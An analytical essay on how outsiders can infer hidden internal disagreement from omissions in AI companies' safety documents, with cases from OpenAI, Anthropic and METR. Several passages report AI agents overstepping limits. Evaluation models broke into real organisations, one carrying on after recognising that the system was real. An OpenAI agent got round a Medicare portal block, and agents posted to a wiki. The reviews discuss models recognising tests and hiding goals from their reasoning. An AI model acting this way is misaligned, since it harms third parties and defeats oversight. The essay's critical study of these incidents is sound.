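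## What later came out behind gaps in AI companies' documents

### GPT-4o and the week of testing

OpenAI launched its model GPT-4o in May 2024 but did not publish the system card until August. In July the Washington Post reported that some safety staff had felt pressured to speed through a new testing procedure because the company's leaders had already set a launch date. The article, which the Sun Journal also carried, relied on three people who spoke anonymously for fear of retaliation. According to the article, OpenAI invited employees to a launch party before testing began, and testers completed the evaluations in a single week despite complaints from staff. Fortune (2024), also citing anonymous sources, reported that testing took nine days.

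OpenAI accepted most of the facts but disputed the conclusion. A representative of the team responsible for the tests told the Post that a week had been enough, but admitted that the timing was "squeezed" and that this was "just not the best way to do it". His team had held dry runs before the model was ready. In April it had also agreed with Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that if the results were alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version that the team had already tested. A spokesperson, Lindsey Held, denied that the company had cut corners and said it would allow more time in future.

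The disagreement was therefore real, but it was about the schedule. According to the Post, the employees expected GPT-4o to pass but were dismayed that OpenAI treated its new safety procedure as an afterthought. An outsider who noticed in May that there was no system card could have guessed correctly that the testers had been in a hurry, but would have been wrong to infer that they thought the model was dangerous, at least in the case of the people the Post described.

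A deadline can be an innocent explanation for a gap in a document, but here the staff were also complaining about the deadline. A reader who attributed the late card only to haste would have been right about the cause but missed the dispute. An innocent explanation does not always rule out disagreement, so it helps to ask whether insiders were likely to object to the cause itself.

The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) appeared a month after the Post's report, so the complaints were already public. It includes a long list of outside testers' names. System cards customarily give testers' names and results, but not how many days the testers had or whether they protested, so it would be normal for a card to omit those details.

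Staff departures and absences gave better clues than documents did. Jan Leike, who had co-led a team working on the risks of far more advanced AI, resigned days after GPT-4o's launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". His co-leader, Ilya Sutskever, had been absent from the company since November 2023, when he voted to remove Sam Altman as chief executive and then quickly recanted. OpenAI announced his resignation the day after the launch. Anyone tracking attendance, as Kremlinologists did with the Bolshoi lists, had six months to notice his absence. But the quarrel behind it was already public and was not about GPT-4o's tests.

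Fortune's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024) reports that the company pledged that share to Leike and Sutskever's team for work on controlling the most dangerous kind of AI. Sources told Fortune that the company never delivered it. When a promise includes a number, outsiders know which figure to ask for later. If the company doesn't supply it, they have some reason to suspect that the figure is low. They would still have to find out whether the team had protested.

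### Studies that OpenAI did not publish

In December 2025 WIRED reported that at least two members of OpenAI's economic research team had quit in frustration over what they could publish (summarised in eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*). One of them, the economist Tom Cunningham, left that September and described in a farewell message to colleagues a tension between doing serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company. DigiconAsia's *Economist’s real reason for resignation from big tech AI firm revealed* (2025) adds that the team had scaled back its studies of which jobs are vulnerable to AI.

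The closest thing to a reply is an internal memo that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, sent shortly after Cunningham left. Briefly's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth*, a digest of the coverage, quotes Kwon as writing that the company should "build solutions" and not just publish research on "hard subjects". He and Cunningham evidently had different ideas of what the team was for, so this disagreement is clearer than the one over GPT-4o, where the company's representative partly agreed with the critics.

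This would have been very hard for outsiders to detect. They can notice a missing card because companies have said they will publish one, but they can't notice an economist's unfinished study unless somebody has announced it. The most they could do was ask whether too many of the published studies were good news.

That test needs several publications. Suppose an unrestricted team would report results that please its employer 70 per cent of the time, and a team whose managers discourage bad news would do so 95 per cent of the time. One pleasing study then has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.7, or about 1.4. Five in a row have a ratio of about 4.6, if their results are independent. That would raise an initial estimate of 30 per cent that managers discourage bad news to 66 per cent. But the five studies would be evidence of selective publication, which a team could also practise willingly. To infer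 disagreement, the reader would need further evidence, such as Cunningham's resignation.

Even resignations are ambiguous until someone explains them. In October 2024, Fortune reported that OpenAI was disbanding the team led by Miles Brundage, which included a group of economic researchers, and moving its staff elsewhere. An outsider could have read this as a demotion for inconvenient research or as an ordinary reorganisation, and the announcement would not have shown which reading was correct.

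### Break-ins that nobody had noticed

Anthropic's disclosure of July 2026 shows that a serious matter can be missing from a company's documents because the company doesn't know about it. During Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations, models had broken into real organisations while looking for a hidden piece of text in what was supposed to be a simulated network. Their prompts stated that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its contractor Irregular. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the dates.

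| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| April | The earliest of the break-ins |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data |
| 23 July | Anthropic began reviewing its old test records, found suspicious ones and stopped all cybersecurity evaluations |
| 24 July | Anthropic had identified all three incidents |
| 27 July | Anthropic notified Irregular and the three organisations |
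| 30 July | Anthropic published its account |

Several system cards had appeared by then, including the June card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and the 30 June card for Sonnet 5. In one of the break-ins, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic doesn't date that run, so the run may have happened before or after the model's card was published.

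Anthropic says neither it nor Irregular knew that the test machines were connected to the internet until the July review. It has an obvious interest in saying so, but the claim is believable because the break-ins took place in 6 of the 141,006 test runs that it reviewed. Someone who picked 1,000 of those runs at random would have had about a 4 per cent chance of opening even one of the six. The two organisations that Anthropic reached hadn't noticed anything either, so no complaint from them could have alerted it.

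The information was nevertheless in Anthropic's files. In all four runs against one organisation, Claude Opus 4.7 had worked out in its written reasoning that the system was real, and carried on. Unlike a ministry, whose secret files contain what some official once wrote or read, an AI company can hold a detailed event record that no human has ever read. The presence of information in such a company's records is therefore weak evidence that anyone there knew it. Anthropic accepted the separate, fair criticism that it and Irregular could have checked the records more thoroughly.

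If no one knew about the break-ins, no one could have disagreed about whether to mention them, so their absence from the June cards is no evidence of suppressed disagreement (a likelihood ratio of 1). METR was in talks to conduct an independent review with access to all the transcripts. The transcripts would show what the models did, but not which employees had read them or when.

The dates also help explain why the Opus 5 card of 24 July rated alignment risk "very low", a rating Anthropic abandoned in August. Some employees knew about the break-ins by the day the card came out, but they had found the first suspicious records only the day before, when most of the long card must already have been written. That left about a day for any argument over the rating, so the evidence more likely came too late for the card and changed the rating afterwards.

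Even on 30 July, Anthropic interpreted the incidents mildly, calling them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure and expressing "cautious optimism".

### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent was looking up Australian spending on medicines when a government website blocked its access to some of the information. The agent got around the block and opened public and non-public files on the Medicare statistics portal. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that OpenAI discovered this on 11 August and notified the government on 10 September by writing to a public mailbox for reports of security flaws. The agency that runs the portal passed the message to Australia's cyber-intelligence service on 15 September. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the government made the incident public on 24 September.

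The government complained of an 84-day delay between the break-in and the email. OpenAI didn't know about the break-in for the first 54 days, so only the 30 days after that are relevant to concealment. Anthropic also didn't know about its break-ins at first, but it told the affected organisations three days after identifying them.

OpenAI published a good deal about safety during those 30 days. The main documents were *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026); a technical report on the Hugging Face attack, with a summary post called *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026); *Path to Astra* (2026); and the *Safety overview* (2026) for its new model, GPT-6 Astra.

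| Date | Subject | Real incidents that OpenAI mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| 18 August | Why it had slowed the training of new models | Hugging Face |
| 26 August | The Hugging Face attack | Hugging Face, and other outside systems that the same agents reached |
| 1 September | Whether Astra was safe enough to release | Hugging Face |
| 3 September | Summary of Astra's safety tests | None |

The posts of 18 August, 1 September and 3 September don't mention the Medicare break-in, but this is less surprising than it seems in retrospect. The safety overview concerns one model, and press reports don't identify the model behind what they call "an OpenAI agent". The 18 August post is mostly about dangerous cyber capabilities, whereas the Medicare agent was doing research on public spending. OpenAI may also have wanted to finish investigating, or to tell the Australians before everyone else, although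 an email to a general mailbox a month later suggests little urgency.

But OpenAI presented these documents as candid. On 18 August it wrote that it was important to be transparent about its changing approach, and on 1 September it promised to be transparent about the remaining risks. In early August it had also disclosed separate incidents in which its models reached the public internet during tests run by outsiders, including the UK's AI Security Institute. A reader could reasonably have expected the company to report a further incident once it had confirmed one.

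In the overview of 3 September, OpenAI did volunteer that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor and less likely to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning. This makes a blanket policy of withholding bad news less likely, but it doesn't explain why the company omitted this particular incident.

### Who suspected it at the time

Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, came close to asking about the Medicare portal. On 2 September, three weeks after OpenAI learned about the portal and eight days before the Medicare email, he wrote to Altman to complain that OpenAI had not properly answered his questions of 10 August. He listed nine that were still open, including how many times in the past year an internally deployed model had acted outside its authorised boundary, and how many of those events OpenAI had disclosed to anyone.

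Casar had two advantages over someone who reads only what a company publishes. He had asked direct questions, and a company that leaves a direct question unanswered can't claim the subject didn't occur to it. He had also noticed that OpenAI, in a footnote to its reply, mentioned "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026" without describing them or giving their number. The phrase may have referred only to the events that led up to the Hugging Face attack, but it was broad enough to include an evaluation on 18 June, so it was worth asking OpenAI which activities it meant.

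He inferred that there might be more incidents, which was all the evidence supported, and he turned out to be right. He did not claim that people at OpenAI disagreed with each other.

The same letter shows that what counts as an omission depends on the reader's standard. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, pointed out that OpenAI's 37-page report leaves out the prompt its researchers gave the agents. Casar wrote that OpenAI and the outside investigators both describe the prompt but don't release it. Readers can therefore learn what the agents were reportedly told to do, but can't check that description against the prompt itself. Forlini suggested that OpenAI may simply not regard changes to a prompt as an important security measure. The company did not reply to her question about it.

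Forlini and Casar also disagree about the period that the outside investigators, from METR and Redwood Research, were allowed to examine. Forlini gives it as 7 to 13 July and Casar as 26 June to 13 July. Both periods start after the Medicare break-in and after the agents first got past OpenAI's internet controls, which Casar dates to 26 May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's own account was less restricted and that the company admitted missing several warnings. The investigators' silence about Medicare is not evidence of anything, because OpenAI had not asked them to look at the weeks when the break-in happened.

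Other outsiders found more without relying on OpenAI's publications. On 4 September researchers led by a group called the Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI's agents had written roughly 17,000 posts on a disused German wiki for software developers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes how they rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. According to Fortune (2026), the posts stopped abruptly after visitors with links to OpenAI came to the site. The researchers took this as evidence that employees had found out and shut the agents down.

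The next day OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode. Calcalist quotes the company as saying that its "misalignment disclosure practices need to expand for this new phase of model capabilities". OpenAI did not immediately explain what it had known or why it had waited, but it promised to publish disclosure rules. On 9 September, *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) reported more activity. In a letter the same day, Blumenthal (2026), a US senator, accused the company of a more sprawling campaign by its agents than it had disclosed. The email to Australia followed on 10 September. The publicity may have hastened it, though OpenAI could equally have been about to send it anyway.

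The wiki researchers were in a similar position to the analysts of the Sino-Soviet split, who could read in Chinese newspapers what Moscow left out. OpenAI controlled its own posts but not a German website's edit history. When a company's product acts on other people's systems, those people's records are usually a better source than the company's own publications.

Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports OpenAI's statement that its models "took actions we did not intend" and that its review had found no evidence of access to patient records. Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor". Employees are less likely to argue over leaving out a minor incident. Some may have pressed for earlier notice and been overruled, or somebody may have been slow to deal with the email. The public facts establish that the incident was concealed, but not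 whether employees disagreed about it.

### Why employees keep quiet

Until May 2024, many former OpenAI employees could not say that a company document was badly misleading without risking a great deal of money. The company asked departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise a former employer. Those who refused stood to lose equity, a stake in the company, that they had already earned. OpenAI had used such terms since at least 2019.

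The agreements also forbade people to reveal that they existed, as Kelsey Piper reported in Vox. This was worse for outside readers than the ban on criticism, because they needed to know how free a former employee was to speak before they could judge what that person's silence meant. The terms became public because Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign and gave Piper the details. Altman said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Within days the company dropped the terms and released most former employees from them.

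Suppose 20 employees privately object to a safety document, and such terms reduce each one's chance of speaking publicly within a year to 2 per cent. The probability that all 20 stay silent is 0.98^20, or 67 per cent, so silence is only 1.5 times as likely if nobody objected as if 20 people did. If each had a 15 per cent chance of speaking, the probability of complete silence would be 0.85^20, about 4 per cent, and silence would be strong evidence that there weren't 20 objectors. The calculation assumes that employees act independently, but one person speaking makes it easier for the next.

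The withdrawal of the terms moved OpenAI from the first case towards the second, but probably not very far, because confidentiality agreements remained. A non-disparagement agreement bans criticism even if it relies on public facts, while a confidentiality agreement bans the disclosure of internal facts even if they are flattering. An employee who knows that testers had only a week still can't say so if she is bound by a confidentiality agreement. In June 2024, after OpenAI had dropped the non-disparagement terms, current and former employees signed an open letter that asked AI companies to exempt staff from confidentiality agreements so they could warn regulators and the public. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence* quotes a newspaper's description of their complaint as being about "recklessness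 and secrecy". A month later, the Post's sources on GPT-4o still wouldn't give their names.

Equity also discourages people from speaking even when no contract mentions it. An employee whose savings are mostly shares in her company has reason to hope nobody publishes anything damaging before she can sell. She can feel this without being cynical, and she may not notice it.

Loyalty is harder to measure. Someone who thinks a test was rushed may stay quiet because she likes the colleagues who rushed it, or because she believes, as losing members of the Fed's committee do, that she can win next time if she stays on good terms with everyone. Cunningham put his criticism in an internal message, and Leike published his after he had resigned. It would have been a mistake to read either man's public silence in the preceding months as agreement. Departures are a more useful signal than silence, because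 people who leave give up their jobs. According to Fortune, about half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff left in the months up to August 2024. People also leave for better offers, but half is a large share to lose within months.

### The selection problem in leaks

These cases can't be used to estimate how often a gap in an AI company's documents hides disagreement. The disputes over GPT-4o and over economic research became public because somebody objected strongly enough to talk to a journalist. When a company leaves something out and everyone inside is content, nobody has a reason to do that.

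The distortion can be large. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 omissions, 100 conceal a serious disagreement and 900 have some other cause. The explanation becomes public for about one in ten of the first group, because those have an unhappy insider, and for about one in a hundred of the second. The public then learns of 10 omissions that hid a disagreement and 9 that did not. A careful reader who collected all 19 would conclude that 53 per cent of omissions hide disagreement, when the true figure is 10 per cent. Collecting more cases would not correct the estimate, because they would be selected in the same way.

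In symbols, let d be the share of omissions that hide disagreement, and let a and b be the chances that the cause becomes public with and without disagreement. The share of disagreement among the publicly explained cases is

da / (da + (1 − d)b)

This equals d only if a and b are the same. For AI companies nobody knows either of them.

The incidents came out through Anthropic's review of its own tests, a wiki's edit history and an announcement by the Australian government. These sources record what happened but not what people thought about it. The forensic record of the portal would look the same even if three people at OpenAI had argued fiercely for telling Australia in August. So it would be a mistake to count the Medicare case as an omission without disagreement and use it to balance the two omissions with disagreement.

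Comparisons between companies have the same problem. Most of the cases here come from OpenAI, which may have more internal disagreement than its competitors, more former employees willing to talk, or more attention from reporters. If twice as many staff object, or the same number object but twice as many of them leak, the number of news stories will be the same. A company with no leaks may have little disagreement or may be very good at keeping people quiet.

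People with strong feelings are also more likely to leak. An employee who thought the GPT-4o schedule was slightly too tight had little reason to risk her job, so the published accounts come from the most upset people and, sometimes, from a spokesperson sent to answer them. Unlike the Fed's transcripts, these accounts mostly omit the range of opinion in between.

Measuring how often such inferences are correct would require listing omissions before anyone knew the reasons for them. A researcher could compare every system card published in a given year with its predecessor, record what was missing, and estimate how likely it was that a dispute had caused each omission. She would then have to wait for records that covered uneventful cases as well as scandals. Court evidence would help, but it would overrepresent disputes because they are what people sue over. Alexander George could check his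 wartime inferences against German files that didn't have to be leaked and that recorded routine decisions as well as dramatic ones.

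## Documents that must, or choose to, report disagreement

Some institutions have a set place in their publications for reporting disagreement. Many courts print dissenting opinions, the Federal Reserve lists members who voted against a decision, and agencies that disagree with an American intelligence estimate can add their objections to it. Where readers expect dissent to be reported, omitting it amounts to claiming that nobody dissented, which is not true of a press release that never mentions the subject. If somebody did dissent, the claim is false and the dissenter may be able to prove it.

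Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that insiders seriously disagree. If they all agree, the place for dissent is certain to be empty, so the likelihood ratio for an empty place is the probability that it stays empty when they disagree.

| How often serious dissenters use the place | Likelihood ratio if it is empty | Estimate of serious disagreement afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Never, or no such place exists | 1 | 30% |
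| 30% of the time | 0.7 | 23% |
| 70% of the time | 0.3 | 11% |

An empty place for dissent in a document is evidence of agreement only if dissenters normally use it. At the Fed, custom discourages them from doing so. If an institution drops a section for objections that it used to print every year, that should worry a reader more than an empty section would.

### The Iraq estimate and the White Paper

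In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies completed a classified estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes. It recorded several dissents, including one from the State Department's intelligence bureau, which did not accept that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. On 4 October, days after Congress received the estimate, the CIA released a 28-page White Paper on the same subject. *Senate Panel Cites Exaggerations in Paper Made Public in 2002*, a 2004 press report reposted by Global Policy Forum, describes the White Paper as the public's only look at the intelligence behind the decision for war.

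The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *White Paper on Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs*, a chapter of its 2004 report, compares passages from the classified estimate and the public White Paper. In the estimate, the agencies wrote "We judge" before stating that all key aspects of Iraq's biological weapons programme were active and that most were larger and more advanced than before the Gulf War. The White Paper omitted "We judge" from an almost identical sentence, which presented the agencies' opinion as fact.

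That change hid uncertainty, not necessarily disagreement, since every agency might have been equally unsure. But according to the Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document*, the committee also listed numerous places where the public version left out important dissenting opinions, overstated what the agencies knew or, in one case, added threatening language. The committee concluded that removing the caveats had "misrepresented their judgments to the public".

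The agencies had started work on the White Paper in May 2002, and the National Security Archive, a research group that collects declassified documents, points to a draft from July. Congress did not insist on a classified estimate until September, so the first drafters can't have cut dissents from that estimate. The Archive draws a harsher conclusion, that the public relations campaign came first and the analysis then conformed to it. Either way, the agencies had recorded their dissents early enough for the CIA to include them in the paper before releasing it.

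The public could not have inferred much from the missing dissents, because White Papers, unlike estimates, had no regular place for them. But a reader who knew how estimates worked had good reason to ask for the original estimate.

The original classified estimate would have shown where the agencies differed, but it would not have corrected every error. Kerr (2004), in *Iraq Intelligence Failures*, reports the committee's finding that major judgments in the estimate, including that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons, were overstated or unsupported by the underlying reports.

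### Directors and auditors who leave

If a director resigns, refuses to stand for re-election or loses the post because of a disagreement, American company law requires the company to describe the disagreement briefly. The rule, as the insurance broker Woodruff Sawyer quotes it, covers a disagreement that the company "believes caused, in whole or in part," the departure, so the company decides whether there is anything to report.

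The rule for auditors is stricter. When an auditor leaves, a listed company must disclose any serious disagreement they had over accounting or the audit during the previous two financial years. It must also ask the auditor for a letter stating whether the auditor agrees with the company's account, and file the letter. If the company wrongly claims there was no disagreement, the auditor is likely to contradict it publicly.

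Even where there is a legal duty to disclose disagreements, readers may not learn why a director left. *Do independent directors tell the truth, the whole truth* (Bar-Hava, Huang and colleagues, 2018) examined the reasons independent directors gave for resigning. Directors were more likely to resign if they had a strong reputation and if the firm went on to perform badly. The evidence was also consistent with directors disguising why they had left. An earlier version of the study, *Do Outside Directors Tell the Truth, the Whole Truth* (Huang, Segal and colleagues), suggests that directors hide the true reason to protect their shareholdings, business relationships and chances of another directorship.

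But a director who leaves because she expects bad results need not disagree with anybody. The other directors may expect the same results and decide to stay. She can truthfully report no disagreement, and shareholders will still not learn what she knows.

Peck, at Marquette University, examined outside directors who publicly announced their resignations. Half said they were busy, and these directors tended to leave firms with somewhat weak performance. The other half criticised the firm as they left. These critics were finance professionals who had served on the audit and compensation committees, so they were well placed to see problems and could probably find another post more easily than most.

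A director's unexpected departure may be more informative than the reason given for it. *The dark side of outside directors*, a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, finds that after directors left unexpectedly, firms had worse share prices and operating results, and were more likely to correct their accounts or face a federal lawsuit for securities fraud. If, for example, 90 per cent of directors with nothing to hide give an innocent reason for leaving, and 70 per cent of those who foresee trouble do the same, hearing an innocent reason should lower a 30 per cent estimate of trouble only to 25 per cent.

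### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

No law makes AI companies publish their reviewers' objections, but Anthropic has chosen to do so for some of its reports. In October 2025 it published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which assesses the risk that its model Claude Opus 4 would sabotage people's work in ways that led to catastrophe. Anthropic released the report with two reviews, one by its internal Alignment Stress-Testing Team and one by METR. Both reviewers endorsed the report's rating of "very low" but doubted some of its evidence and arguments. The report's main writers replied that they did not endorse every concern and had chosen to publish without waiting for consensus.

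This is recorded dissent in both directions, much more specific than a vote count. METR has since reviewed other Anthropic reports in the same way.

| Report | What METR mainly disputed | METR's view of the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot report on Opus 4 (October 2025) | Opus 4 might pursue bad goals without writing about them in its reasoning, and might recognise tests | Agreed that the risk was very low |
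| Sabotage report on Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | The model might recognise tests, and little evidence set an upper limit on its abilities | Agreed, but would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks |
| Section on automated research in the February 2026 Risk Report | The main evidence was a weak staff survey, and AI could speed up research dangerously before automating all of it | Agreed, but thought the report's own evidence inadequate |

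In the third verdict, METR agreed with the conclusion because of outside evidence, including its own tests. It wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in the original report. A reader told only that METR agreed would find this hard to guess.

Published reviews also understate how much the two sides disagreed at first. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), an earlier version of that review listed 23 issues, six of them significant. The published version lists 12, three of them significant, mainly because Anthropic had revised its report in response, so most of the missing objections were settled rather than suppressed. For Opus 4.6, METR published both its first review and the updated one, so readers can see that it dropped two significant and six minor issues after Anthropic's changes.

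One exchange during the pilot shows why it helps to ask a company follow-up questions. METR gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, including one about "training pressure" on the model's written reasoning. This means training that rewards or penalises what the model writes there, which could teach it to hide bad intentions. Anthropic first answered that the pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and the report's writers revised some sections. The first answer was probably an honest mistake, but it would have stayed in the record if METR had not asked for details.

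METR also asked whether anyone had blown the whistle about the report or the documents it relied on. Anthropic replied that it had received no reports of noncompliance with its safety framework related to sabotage risks. That answer is reassuring about rule-breaking, but an employee who only disagrees with a risk rating has no noncompliance to report.

METR had planned to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's checklist answers, but had interviewed only one by the time it published. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the answers. But if one employee in ten knew of a serious inconsistency, a single interview with a randomly chosen employee would miss it 90 per cent of the time. METR acknowledged in a forum comment that it had to assume good faith for many claims, and that its methods would not stop a developer from gaming the review.

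### How the reviewers checked redactions

METR compared the redacted and unredacted versions of both sabotage reports and asked four questions about the missing text:

1. How much had Anthropic removed, and what kind of information was it?
2. Were the reasons it gave publicly the real ones?
3. Was the balance between the company's interests and the public's reasonable?
4. Did any of the removed text bear on METR's disagreements with the report?

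In the pilot report, METR found that the redactions were small, justified on balance and marked where they occurred. It considered only two kinds of redacted information important to its assessment: estimates of how much more computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into an earlier model, and details of how Opus 4 differed from Opus 4.1. METR asked Anthropic to summarise this information, and the final report includes more about it.

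The Opus 4.6 report contained five redactions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic had labelled one of them "intellectual property protection" although it contained commercially sensitive information and no intellectual property. METR also thought Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little downside. These complaints are minor, but they make the rest of METR's check more believable because METR evidently read the passages and was willing to object.

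This kind of check covers only text that was once in the report. Anthropic also told METR things privately that never appeared in any draft, and METR did not assess whether each of those things should have been public.

Anthropic could have vetoed METR's Opus 4.6 review, though METR wants to limit such control to redactions in future. METR rephrased one minor point to reveal less about how Opus 4.6 had changed from its predecessor, and told readers it had done so.

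Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, could have requested an external review of the August 2026 Risk Report, but thezvi noted that it had not. Because the Trust has no custom of requesting reviews, it is hard to tell whether the trustees thought one unnecessary or did not consider it. The report did include a review by Claude, Anthropic's model, which raised at least one of thezvi's concerns about the alignment tests. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* adds that Claude read an account of an incident that outsiders can see only in redacted form. Claude's review may help readers find weak arguments, but Anthropic trained Claude, so its approval is poor evidence that an independent reviewer would approve.

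### What happened to five answers in a staff survey

Before releasing Opus 4.6, Anthropic asked 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Three thought this was likely and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic contacted these five, whose answers suggested a higher risk, and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

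The system card gave the original answers and described the follow-up. But in the sabotage report, Anthropic wrote that 0 of 16 participants believed the model could do this. METR thought this overstated the result. As with the Iraq papers, one document recorded a minority view and another on the same subject left it out. Here both documents were public, so anyone could compare them.

The figure of 0 was also wrong. In the original version of its later review, METR (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had counted one of the five as a negative response, although that person had never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. The correct result was that fifteen people thought the threshold less than 50 per cent likely and one had not said. METR dropped the objection from its updated review because it expected Anthropic to correct the error.

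Only the five employees with worrying answers had to explain themselves. If a tenth of all respondents misunderstood the question, about one of the eleven reassuring answers was probably mistaken too, but nobody checked those. The five may also have felt pressure to back down. METR received summaries of the conversations and saw no reason to think the pressure was strong.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes further problems with the survey. Staff learned from the survey's title and first line that Anthropic would use the results to decide whether the model had reached a danger threshold. A table heading referred to capabilities that "we don't expect to see". The lowest probability anyone could choose was "<50%", so an employee who put the chance at 45 per cent had to give the same answer as one who put it at 1 per cent.

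Anthropic surveyed 18 people about its later model Claude Mythos Preview. *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card*, a forum post, quotes the card as reporting that one of them thought the company already had a replacement for an entry-level researcher. This is useful information, but readers can easily discount a minority of one in 18 unless they know how well that person knew the model and the reasons for that person's view.

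### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Until then, most outside evaluators had tested a finished model or reviewed a company's report. Under Anthropic's plan, embedded evaluators would have access much like an employee's, so they could watch training, talk to staff and see how the company builds and deploys its models. They could therefore hear about disagreements that never reach a draft.

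Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, published in October, cited two people familiar with the negotiations who said that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October, partly because they feared that evaluators would take secrets to competitors. According to one person, Anthropic's position in some of the talks had changed by 8 October.

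Anthropic told Reuters that the evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. For new firms, it reserved the right to comment on reports and approve them. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. If OpenAI keeps to this, a report with no such notice will be some evidence that it removed nothing important. A company with a right of approval could use it without readers being able to tell.

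The first embedded evaluator is Faculty, part of the consulting firm Accenture. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* (Tom's Guide) reports that Anthropic will pay for the work and that Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that firms doing this work should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. If Faculty counts as a new firm under Anthropic's policy, Anthropic may also have to approve what Faculty publishes. These ties don't prove that Faculty will be lenient, but they would make a favourable report less convincing.

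OpenAI fired three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were "afraid to speak". OpenAI disputed his description and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. The public evidence does not establish why OpenAI fired them. But if employees believe Balesni, they may tell embedded evaluators less, regardless of what the contracts allow.

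For METR's industry-wide *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to internal models and private information without gaining the right to approve the public report. Evaluators may still concede some redactions, and this report opens with a "redaction summary statement" that, except where noted, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. If METR repeats the exercise and leaves out that statement, the omission would be striking.

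But the companies could withdraw silently at any point before approving the release of any private information. Readers know that four companies stayed to the end, but not whether a fifth left. METR also removed some interesting supporting details at the companies' request without mentioning each one, because it did not consider them highly relevant to its conclusions.

### Whether publishing dissent discourages it

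People may speak less openly if they expect others to publish what they say. There is some support for this at the Fed, where formal dissents became rarer after members learned that the public would eventually read transcripts of their meetings. METR, which depends on good relations with the companies, is unusually frank about its restraint. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. Resigning directors also appear to guard their words, though they have reasons to do so without a disclosure rule.

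Some evidence suggests that publication does not always suppress criticism. Two Anthropic employees, Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger, put their names to the internal review of the pilot report, which raised doubts about their own company's arguments. METR's reviews contain many detailed objections, even though Anthropic could have vetoed at least two of the reviews. But nobody has published a comparison of what AI company staff said internally before and after their employer began publishing reviews, so it is unknown how much publication changes what they say.

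Publishing dissent can still help outsiders even if it makes people more cautious about dissenting. In the earlier example, if dissenters used the place for dissent only 30 per cent of the time instead of 70, an empty place would lower the reader's estimate of the chance of disagreement to 23 per cent instead of 11. That is weaker evidence, but without such a place the reader would have none. The company may lose more than the reader does, because an objection can't improve the product if an engineer is afraid to raise it.

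The risk to the speaker matters a great deal. A director who publicly criticises a board puts her name to it, whereas the Opus 4.6 card reported five employees' answers without names. Anthropic still knew who those employees were, and contacted them directly about their answers. A fully anonymous survey would have protected them but made it impossible to find out who had misread the question. An outside organisation could have collected the answers and followed up without identifying the employees to Anthropic, which could then have published the counts from before and after the follow-up.

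## A complete reading of one safety document, with numbers

This example uses an invented company, Quillon, and an invented system card for its new model, Quillon 4. A reader who has kept Quillon's two previous cards suspects that staff who assessed the model's biological risks seriously disagreed with the published conclusion, and that managers kept the dispute out of the card. Quillon has never published reviewers' objections, so their absence from this card is not evidence of a hidden dispute.

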